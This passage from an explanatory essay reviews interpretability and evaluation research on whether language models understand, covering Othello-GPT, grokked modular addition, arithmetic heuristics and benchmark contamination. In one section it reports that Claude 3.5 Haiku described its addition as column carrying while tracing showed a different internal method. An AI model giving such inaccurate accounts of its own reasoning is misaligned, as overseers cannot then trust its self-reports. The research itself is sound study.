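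The last requirement is that the feature can be wrong, for example by responding strongly to another red bridge. As with the frog and the bee, that response is a mistake only if the feature's function is to detect the Golden Gate. Beckmann and Queloz accept Mollo and Millière's view that training gives features such functions. They also cite the steered model's output that it is a bridge, which clearly misapplies a concept. But steering caused that mistake, so it doesn't show what the feature's function was beforehand. Of the four requirements, this one depends most on a theory of representation and least on the experiment.

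### From concepts to facts

Having a feature for the bridge is an example of conceptual understanding, the lowest of the three tiers in Beckmann and Queloz's account. The second tier concerns facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and the third concerns general principles. Their main example of the third tier is a small network that first memorised sums in clock arithmetic and later developed a general method for them.

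A language model could store a fact in the layers that work on one token at a time. The weights in these layers can link one direction in the space of activations to another. If the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction is active, suitable weights add activity along the "in San Francisco" direction, which later layers can use. Experiments that interfere with the single-token layers support the idea that they play a large part in recalling facts.

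Claude 3.5 uses at least two pathways to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Words such as "plays" and "sport" activate features for sports in general, including football. "Michael Jordan" strongly activates the basketball feature and suppresses the alternatives. This second pathway looks like stored knowledge about Jordan. Unlike a memorised sentence, it could help with any wording that activates the Jordan feature.

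Links of this kind stay fixed after training, but many facts change. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, so a model that always links it to San Francisco needs a way to block the link when a story is set in 1900. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a feature for the year could do this, though they know of no test of the idea. A board game provides much better evidence about how models handle changing facts.

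### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, and later moves can flip them back, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on a square.

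In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT to continue such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on the board except the four central ones, which are full from the start. The researchers gave it no rules and no picture of the board, and did not reward it for winning. One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. Another learned from four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, and the researchers kept the rest for testing.

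The version trained on random games chose an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another network on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. It still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. Some positions from games that begin with C5 may still have appeared in its training data, because different move sequences can lead to the same board.

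The researchers then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares. Training had apparently added little, because the same kind of probe was wrong on about 27% for an untrained network, whose random calculations still preserve some information about the moves. Nonlinear probes did much better, with errors as low as 1.7% for the network trained on random games. On the untrained network they got about 25% wrong, so the probes were probably not working out the board by themselves.

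To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues gradually adjusted the activations until the probe's output for a chosen square changed, for example from white to black. They had to repeat this at each later layer, because the network would otherwise partly restore the original disc from information the edit had not reached. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

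If the edited board allowed eight moves, for example, they took the network's top eight and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out, so one wrong choice counts as two errors. Across 1,000 positions that could arise in a real game, the network averaged 0.12 errors, or about six wrong moves per hundred boards, compared with 2.68 errors without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, and the averages were 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The network can't have learned the right answers for those boards from examples, so this is very strong evidence that it used the board representation to choose its moves.

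The linear probes' failure turned out to depend on what the researchers had looked for. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, returned to the network trained on random games. Beckmann and Queloz relate that Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and that linear probes could then read every square with near-perfect accuracy. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. If the network stores "mine" as a single direction, the activity for a black disc switches back and forth with each move, and no straight boundary can collect all the black discs on one side. When Nanda and colleagues erased discs from the representation, the network produced moves that were legal only without those discs.

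These results answer much of the sceptic's comparison with jet streams, because the board is easy to read from the activations and editing it there changes the moves in the right way. Beckmann and Queloz add that when they plotted the directions the probes had found, neighbouring squares appeared next to each other in a rough grid. This is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues had seen a fainter grid even with an untrained network, and neither study showed that the network uses the arrangement.

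### Many local rules behind the board

A network can keep an accurate record of the board without having a general rule for updating it. A programmer would probably write one procedure for every move, which starts from the new disc, looks along each line and flips the trapped discs. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose work Beckmann and Queloz summarise, found that some parts of Othello-GPT instead apply only to particular cases, such as a rule that updates certain squares when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts detect specific patterns that make a move legal. "Clock neurons" track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common late in the game, such as those at the edge.

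Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that the network seemed to rely less on its board representation in the last few moves. They suggested that simpler shortcuts become good enough once few empty squares remain.

The editing experiments still show that Othello-GPT has a record of the board that affects its moves, but Lin and colleagues' findings limit what we can conclude from that record. Othello-GPT reaches the second tier because it tracks facts that change during the game. To reach the third, it would need something like the programmer's procedure instead of a large collection of rules for particular squares.

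It is also uncertain how far the result extends beyond games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. The models also learned similar features, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that used no labelled examples. So the original result wasn't peculiar to one small network. But these models were trained specifically on Othello, where the board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the moves determine all of them. A news report leaves out most of what happened, so keeping track of the events it describes is a different task.

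### Good directions from an impossible map

A network's high rate of legal moves in a game is poor evidence that it has a world model if most moves are legal anyway. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, and the only rule is that they can't choose a full column. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

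They developed stricter tests and tried them on taxi routes in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained one network on the shortest routes, a second on the shortest routes after slightly varying the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. The training sets ranged from 2.9 million to 91 million sequences.

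When the networks were given pairs of places that had not appeared together in training, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid. The shortest-path network found the shortest possible route 97% of the time. A linear probe could usually identify from the activations which intersection the taxi had reached.

One of the stricter tests, compression, checks whether a network accepts the same directions to a destination after two routes to the same corner, which might be north then east and east then north. A network with a consistent map should do so, because the valid directions depend only on the corner and the destination. The other test, distinction, checks whether the network identifies which continuations are valid from one place but not from another. A perfect score on either test is 1.

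| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Probes recover the taxi's location from the network's activations very accurately, but the network's compression scores are poor because the directions it accepts from a location still depend on how the taxi got there. The network therefore contains information about the taxi's location that it doesn't fully use.

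Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map on which a network's routes would be possible. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't be drawn using real ones. The map for the random-walk network contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, the researchers drew a map from correct routes into which they had introduced random errors at the same rate as the network's. That map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just occasional slips in following a correct map.

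A practical test sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a different legal one, as if a street were closed. When each turn had a 1% chance of replacement, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to about two thirds. With a 10% chance, fewer than one route in ten was valid. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% of its routes when random detours replaced half its turns.

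The random-walk network produced the strange map but handled detours well, which complicates the study's usual lesson that an incoherent map makes a network fragile. It plainly lacked a fully consistent map, but it had enough local knowledge of the streets to recover from most surprises. The shortest-path network is the better example of fragility, probably in part because taxis rarely left the best route in its training data. In terms of the three tiers, both networks have something like concepts of places and many of the facts about which streets connect them, but not a single coherent body of facts.

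The same tests give a better result for Othello. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, and it produced nearly perfect games even when the researchers replaced some of its moves. The network trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as its moves were replaced. Citing "the Othello result" as if it covered both networks is therefore risky. Random games cover a wider range of positions than expert play does, which seems to help a network learn how the board works.

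Vafa and colleagues also tested chatbots from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to settle the seating. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same seatings possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set, so it scored only 0.21 on compression. The highest compression score among the eight models was 0.53. A language model can therefore solve a puzzle reliably without treating equivalent descriptions of it alike, though these results are little evidence of what later models can do.

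### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained those paths with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, this tests for the third tier.

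They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and turned the positions over time into sequences. A network with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the force to a quarter.

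To look for this law, the researchers gave the network a little training on a new task, predicting forces, and examined its predictions for points it hadn't been trained on. They chose this over a probe because, they argue, a probe can't tell which of several descriptions of a situation the network uses when all of them can be read from the same activations. A system that already works with forces should need only a few examples to predict them. The researchers gave the network the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

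They then trained it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples. None was Newton's law, and three left out distance. A simpler method that used the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law all five times, so the task was possible with the right information.

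The experiment establishes that a single correct law did not guide the network's predictions of force. The five formulas, which have attracted attention because they look absurd, shouldn't be taken as five laws inside the network. If predictions are poor, a program that searches for formulas will tend to fit accidental patterns in each sample. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network behaves as if it used different laws.

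One could also object that the test was unfair because the force on a planet depends on its mass, which its orbit doesn't reveal. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. The researchers answered this objection fairly well with three checks. For the solar system, they rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the mass made no difference. In the search for formulas, they included two known forces from each test system, which left only the changing distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it did no better. Still, nothing in the original training required the network to calculate a force, since Kepler's ellipses are enough for predicting positions.

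Vafa and colleagues applied the same approach to Othello, where their findings are harder to interpret. They trained a network on Othello games and then gave it new tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the right answer depended only on the board. The network was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for two sequences of moves that led to the same board. But its earlier training had clearly taught it something useful about the board. When they trained it to tell which colour had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network that had never learned Othello.

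Part of the explanation may be that the networks group together boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, their incorrect boards often still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Training a network to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish such boards. This is compatible with the editing experiments by Li and colleagues, which tested whether the network used its board record for the task it had learned. Using the record for a new task after a few examples is a further ability, which people usually expect of someone who understands a subject.

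The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, whereas chatbots' training data includes physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the values at the others. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor. The prompt described the planet as orbiting a sun but didn't identify the numbers as forces. A model could therefore fail because it didn't recognise them, or because it lost track while writing out hundreds of values. Asking the models to name the quantity first, and letting them run code, would help show whether they failed for these reasons or because they didn't apply a law that all three could probably recite.

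## Do models learn general rules or collections of shortcuts?

A network can predict orbits accurately without learning the law behind them. On simpler tasks, small networks sometimes do learn a general rule, but only long after they have memorised their training examples. Researchers call this late change grokking, after the novelist Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

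The best-studied example is modular addition, the kind of addition used for hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. With a modulus p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and p is subtracted from any sum of p or more.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task with p = 113. Their main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest, much like a table of stored answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%.

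### Adding angles

The researchers examined the network's parameters and activations to find out what had changed. They found that it represented the numbers as points on a circle and added them as angles.

For example, when p = 7, the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The two angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. This is the right answer, since 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2. Angles repeat every 360°, so the network needs no separate step to subtract 7.

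The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then gives every possible answer c a score made of terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), where a and b are the numbers to add and 2π is a full turn in radians. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when c is the correct answer. The whole number k is a frequency, and it sets how far around the circle each step from one number to the next goes. For 5 + 4 with p = 7, the scores are:

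| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency would put 2 first, but its neighbours 1 and 3 would score fairly close to it. Using several frequencies widens the gap, because only the right answer scores highly at every frequency. Having several matters more with 113 numbers, where k = 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

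The evidence that the network works this way is very good. A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network's error rose sharply. When they kept the five and removed nearly everything else, the error fell by 70%, so what they removed had mostly been adding error.

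Once they knew the method, they re-examined the long period in which accuracy on new sums hardly moved. At different points in training, they removed the five frequencies and measured the error on the training sums. For the first 1,400 passes, the network learned those sums without relying on the frequencies, so it was memorising. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing the frequencies raised the error more and more, even though the intact network's performance stayed flat. The network was building the general method while it still had its memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only afterwards, as the network lost those answers.

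The cause seems to be weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's parameters towards zero during training. The circular method needs smaller parameters than memorising thousands of answers, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked. With enough training examples, the networks learned to handle new sums without the long delay.

On a test after 9,000 passes, this network would have looked little better than a table of stored answers, although it had already learned most of the general method. This supports the model-based account of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz place the finished network in their third tier and add that a network's internal complexity typically falls when it groks. The example is clean but very narrow, because the network can only add and has no symbol for any number above 112.

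The task doesn't determine the method either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same sums. Some simple networks without attention used every available frequency, as in the table above, while transformers used far fewer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the frequencies emerge from random starting values through a "lottery ticket" mechanism. That term usually refers to parts of a network that come to dominate because they happened to start with favorable values.

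### A bag of heuristics

Small networks can learn ordinary addition too. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained one to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out its algorithms. They then copied it into a larger network, which they trained mainly on subtraction. The larger network reused the addition circuits for both addition and subtraction. But these networks did only arithmetic, whereas a language model learns arithmetic from text on many subjects.

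In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models released between 2021 and 2024, mainly the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3. They gave it short problems that it answered correctly, such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of the model contributed to the answer, they replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the part contributes, the swap should make 158 less likely and 38 more likely. They found that a few attention units copied the numbers and the operation to the final position, where layers in the second half of the network produced the answer.

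They then did the same with single neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the answers right. The researchers plotted how active each of these neurons was for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed a simple pattern. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others were active when, for example, the first number was even. A program compared each neuron with a list of such patterns and found a match for 91% of the neurons.

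Rough rules of this kind can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose a model is given 226 − 68. One neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results from 140 to 165, and a third boosts results that end in 8. 158 is the only result that all three boost, although none of them computes the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

To check that the model used these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons that matched one pattern, such as "the first number is even". Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern, which had averaged 95%, fell by an average of 29%. It fell less on other problems. In a second experiment, they switched off neurons from several of the patterns that a single problem fitted. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from patterns the problem didn't fit. The model therefore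 depended on particular neurons for particular problems, and the researchers could predict which ones from the numbers in the problem alone.

Llama 3 still got some problems wrong, even with numbers below 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues found that the heuristics added less to the correct answer's score on these problems. The researchers had first suspected that too few heuristics applied, but slightly more applied than on the problems the model got right. They also followed Pythia, another of the models, through most of its training and found no equivalent of grokking. The heuristics accumulated gradually, and no general method replaced them.

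This is good evidence that the neurons matter, but it is less clear that they are only a collection of separate rules. The researchers examined one neuron at a time, looking for patterns that people can recognise. A neuron in the grokked network would also look like a separate rule if examined this way, since most of that network's neurons respond to the numbers in regular waves. The general method appears only when we see how the waves combine.

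*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three mid-sized language models do something similar, arranging numbers along a helix and adding them by a version of the circular method. The helix is like a spiral staircase with ten steps to each turn, where the direction of a step shows a number's last digit and its height shows roughly how large the number is.

Nikankin and colleagues had already argued, in reply to similar earlier work, that wave-like features are only part of the mechanism. The two descriptions overlap a good deal. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 is active at every tenth number, so it is both a heuristic and a wave. Researchers still dispute whether a single formula ties most of the neurons together, as it does in the grokked network. If such a formula exists, the errors on small numbers suggest that these models apply it imperfectly.

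### Two routes to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute network with more interpretable features, traced which features affected which others, and then tested the results by changing features in the original model.

To add 36 and 59, the model uses two main paths at once. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other determines the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to one for sums that end in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The paths are partly separate, since suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, which has the wrong last digit but the right tens digit.

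The researchers asked the model for the sum in one word, then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. But when the researchers traced how it reached 95 in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method.

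The model's explanation describes a valid way to get 95, but it is wrong as a report of what the model did. This matters for self-critical understanding because a model with a faulty size path wouldn't find the fault by checking whether it had carried the 1. One sum doesn't show how common such mismatches are. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and they say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

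The feature for adding 6 and 9 is far more general than a memorised sum. It was active when the model read a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes that began at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. For (4 + 5) × 3, the model used the sum 9 as an intermediate result and correctly gave 27. The model had evidently learned when to add and how to use the result, even in text without a plus sign.

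A model can also use a shortcut and a more principled method together to produce a single answer. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could do this by associating Dallas directly with Austin, and the researchers found some sign of such a shortcut. They also found that Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento", which a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not explain.

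### Mistakes that people share

When a model solves one version of a problem and fails another with the same structure, critics often conclude that it isn't reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked whether people would pass the same test. They gave 433 short problems about everyday events to 46 language models, and gave each of 142 people a selection of them. In one problem, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader must choose whether Chicago is now north or south of him. In another, a painting replaces Chicago. The answer is "north" both times because turning around doesn't move anything.

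People averaged only 71%. They got 64% right on problems about compass directions and distant things such as cities, and 58% on such problems when the things were nearby. Many models also did poorly on these kinds of problem. Google's Gemma 4 12B, which averaged 61%, matched the human answers most closely. Its results across the different kinds of problem had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 is the maximum.

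Carelessness doesn't fully explain the people's mistakes. A second group later retried the problems they had got wrong, and those who had failed a problem were much more likely to fail it again. Some wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

Small changes of wording had large effects. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said that the coffee would get colder. Fewer than 1% said the same of a stew on the table. Studdiford and Lupyan treat the difference between coffee and stew as irrelevant, but it may matter, because someone who turns on the stove near a stew probably means to heat it, while coffee on a table is probably ready to drink. The researchers accept that their problems are somewhat ambiguous. The compass problems are better evidence of real mistakes, because no sensible reading puts the painting south of Ali.

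They then looked for the cause inside the models, focusing on attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. They altered each problem in some ways that changed the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and in others that didn't, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. They copied each head's activity from the altered versions into the original and measured the effect on the model's choice. They classed a head as abstraction-sensitive if the versions with a different answer had more effect, and as content-sensitive if the versions with the same answer did.

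The models had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads. Switching off the most content-sensitive heads in Gemma 4 12B quickly made its answers less like people's. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive ones reduced that similarity less than switching off heads at random did. The same pattern appeared in the combined results from 15 models, and the researchers concluded that content-sensitive mechanisms produce the human-like answers.

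This result was partly predictable, because people's answers differ between the painting and the mountain, and a head that ignores the difference between them can't reproduce that. But the problems also differed in structure, so it is surprising that abstraction-sensitive heads mattered so little.

The conclusion may not extend to the strongest models in the study. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average, and their answers were less like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan did not examine these two models internally. They suspect such models match patterns better rather than reason more abstractly, but have no direct evidence for this.

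### If people use shortcuts too

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that if sensitivity to irrelevant details showed that models don't really reason, it would show the same about people. This is a good reply to anyone who draws a general conclusion about models from a few odd mistakes. But it doesn't show that models understand, because we could also say that neither the person nor the model understood that particular problem. Someone who puts the painting south of Ali has failed to apply what they know about compass directions, even if they apply it well elsewhere.

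The experiment also didn't test whether models can recognize their mistakes after making them. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that a person who gets the painting problem wrong can step back and see the error, though people in the second group often failed to do this when they saw a problem again. Still, recognizing an error is closer to self-critical understanding than the first answer is.

Similar mistakes don't establish that people and models share a mechanism. The models learned from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up human habits of inference without working as people do. The researchers could switch off parts of a model, but their evidence about people is entirely behavioural.

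### When shortcuts amount to a rule

A large enough bag of heuristics might work as well as a rule. Suppose a model used the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe and got every sum up to 1,000 right. There are 501,501 such sums, counting 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 separately, and the researchers found only 3,200 important neurons for each operation. The model would have greatly compressed the table of answers, but as with Block's machine, nobody could discover that it lacked a rule by asking it questions within that range. On an ability-based account that considers only this range, the model would understand addition.

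For some tasks this seems right. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves on a game board, because the board has a fixed size. They think arithmetic is different because there are infinitely many numbers, and no heuristic is likely to work for all of them. But the grokked network also handles only a limited range of numbers, and few people would call its method a collection of shortcuts.

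A better way to distinguish rules from shortcuts is by how well correct answers on some inputs predict correct answers on others. The grokked network uses the same calculation for every pair, which is why training on 30% of the pairs was enough for the rest. A model that uses heuristics relies on different neurons for different sums, so success with sums near 150 is weaker evidence about sums near 900. The difference is one of degree, because some of these neurons, such as one that detects even numbers, help across the whole range.

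Shortcuts can also be parts of a rule. Column addition, as taught in school, relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, and carrying extends that table to numbers of any length. A language model could do the same by writing out a long sum column by column in its chain of thought and using its feature for 6 + 9 whenever those digits share a column. Nikankin and colleagues did not test this, because their models had to give the answer immediately. Llama 3 also reads a number such as 226 as one token, which hides the separate digits, and the researchers say that models with a token for each digit might work differently.

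Beckmann and Queloz suggest asking which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task, instead of trying to classify language models as a whole. That fits the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used a rough estimate and a small table for one question and an intermediate step for another. A correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Without access to the model's internals, the best way to find out is to ask questions on which a rule and a shortcut would give different answers, such as familiar problems with altered details.

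## How can a test separate memory from reasoning?

A model can answer a question correctly because it remembers the answer or because it has a method that would also work on a new question. To tell these apart, researchers compare its scores on two sets of problems that call for the same reasoning, one that was probably in its training data and one that probably wasn't. If the model depends on memory, it should do worse on the second set. But it would also do worse if the new problems were harder, so a good study also gives both sets to people.

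Suppose a model scores 88% on problems it has seen and 52% on new ones, while people score 85% and 80% on the same two sets. The model's score drops by 36 points and people's by 5. If people's drop shows how much harder the new problems are, difficulty explains 5 points of the model's drop and leaves 31 unexplained.

Some problems are harder for models than for people for reasons that have little to do with memory, such as having to count the letters inside a token, so we can't conclude that the model had memorised 31% of the answers. If the new problems really are new, the model can't have remembered the answers to the 52% it got right. With only 100 problems in each set, the margin of error on the 36-point drop is about 12 points either way.

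### Searching for leaked questions

A test is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Developers rarely publish their full training data, so researchers have to look for contamination indirectly. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tried three methods on six models released in 2024 and 2025, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.

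They began by searching the web for 513 of the questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this standard, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The figure for philosophy was 66.7%, but that is only six questions out of nine. A question found on the web may not be in the training data, and the search would miss translations or loose paraphrases that are in the training data.

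Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination added about 4 percentage points to the models' scores. They calculated this by multiplying the models' accuracy by the contamination rate and by a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 = 0.04), not by comparing contaminated questions with clean ones.

Their second method was to have GPT-4o reword 100 questions so that they described things indirectly instead of naming them. The average score fell, but it's unclear by how much. The drop is 7 points in the results by model and 11.5 in the results by subject, although both come from the same experiment and should nearly agree. An indirect description can also make a question harder even for someone who has never seen it, and without human scores we can't tell how much of the drop this explains.

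In the third method, models had to restore either a hidden word from the question or a hidden wrong option. This method flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised, which is much too high as an estimate of contamination because a model can often work out what is missing. Someone who knows a little biology could fill the gap in "plants make sugar by ____" without having seen the sentence before. Wrong options are harder to guess, and the models restored only 14.2% of them exactly. Some wrong options are still easy to guess, for example when the other options are three of the four seasons.

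DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, close to the 25% that guessing would give, and never restored a masked word exactly. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memorisation, but it seems more likely that the scoring program misread the model's answers.

### New problems from an old textbook

Researchers can avoid some of this work by writing new problems. Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) did so in *Beyond Memorization* for a standard exercise in computer science courses, building a finite automaton. This is a diagram that reads a string one letter at a time, moves from state to state, and then accepts or rejects the string. For example, an automaton might have to accept strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a. It has to keep track of the last three letters, and each could be a or b, so it needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.

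GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash all solved a textbook problem but failed a new variant, in which the fourth-to-last letter had to be "a" and "bb" could never come before an "a". The models scored between 84% and 90% on 90 problems with solutions available online. On 180 new problems, Grok scored 59%, Gemini 29% and GPT-5.1 21%.

These drops of 30 to 64 points don't show how much the models relied on memory, because the two sets weren't equally hard and nobody tested people on them. A program produced 120 of the 180 new problems by generating random automata and converting them into long formulas full of nested brackets. The researchers rated 74 of the 180 as hard, meaning they needed at least 13 states or combined at least five constraints. Students would surely do worse on these than on a problem like "ends with ab".

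Some of the mistakes are more informative than the scores. One formula described all strings of two or more letters that end in "a". A model treated it as describing all strings that end in "a", which wrongly includes the single letter "a". The model had apparently replaced an unusual description with a similar, common one.

The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. All three models did slightly worse when the researchers told them to reason step by step, but Gemini's score rose from 29% to 54% when they told it to work through four standard construction methods. A low score on a first attempt is therefore a poor guide to the most a model can do.

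Shelat and colleagues also gave the models up to three hints on problems they had got wrong. The first hint listed strings that the model's automaton wrongly accepted or rejected. If that didn't help, the second identified the kind of step that had gone wrong, such as interpreting the formula. The third gave the exact error, such as a missing arrow between two states. All three models eventually solved every easy problem. But even after the third hint, they left 20% to 38% of the medium problems and 39% to 54% of the hard ones unsolved.

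When a model still fails after someone has told it where the error is, it probably has trouble keeping the whole diagram consistent, since correcting one arrow may mean changing several others. This is a real limitation, but it is different from relying on memory, and a student without paper might have it too. The successes are also hard to interpret, because the study didn't include a condition in which the models tried again without a hint. In Chen and colleagues' terms, a success after a hint is evidence about an embedded system, which includes whoever supplied the hint.

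### Stating a concept and using it

Before building any automata, the three models correctly answered all 50 questions about the definitions and properties involved. A teacher would normally take this as a good sign, because a student who can explain what an automaton is can usually build a simple one.

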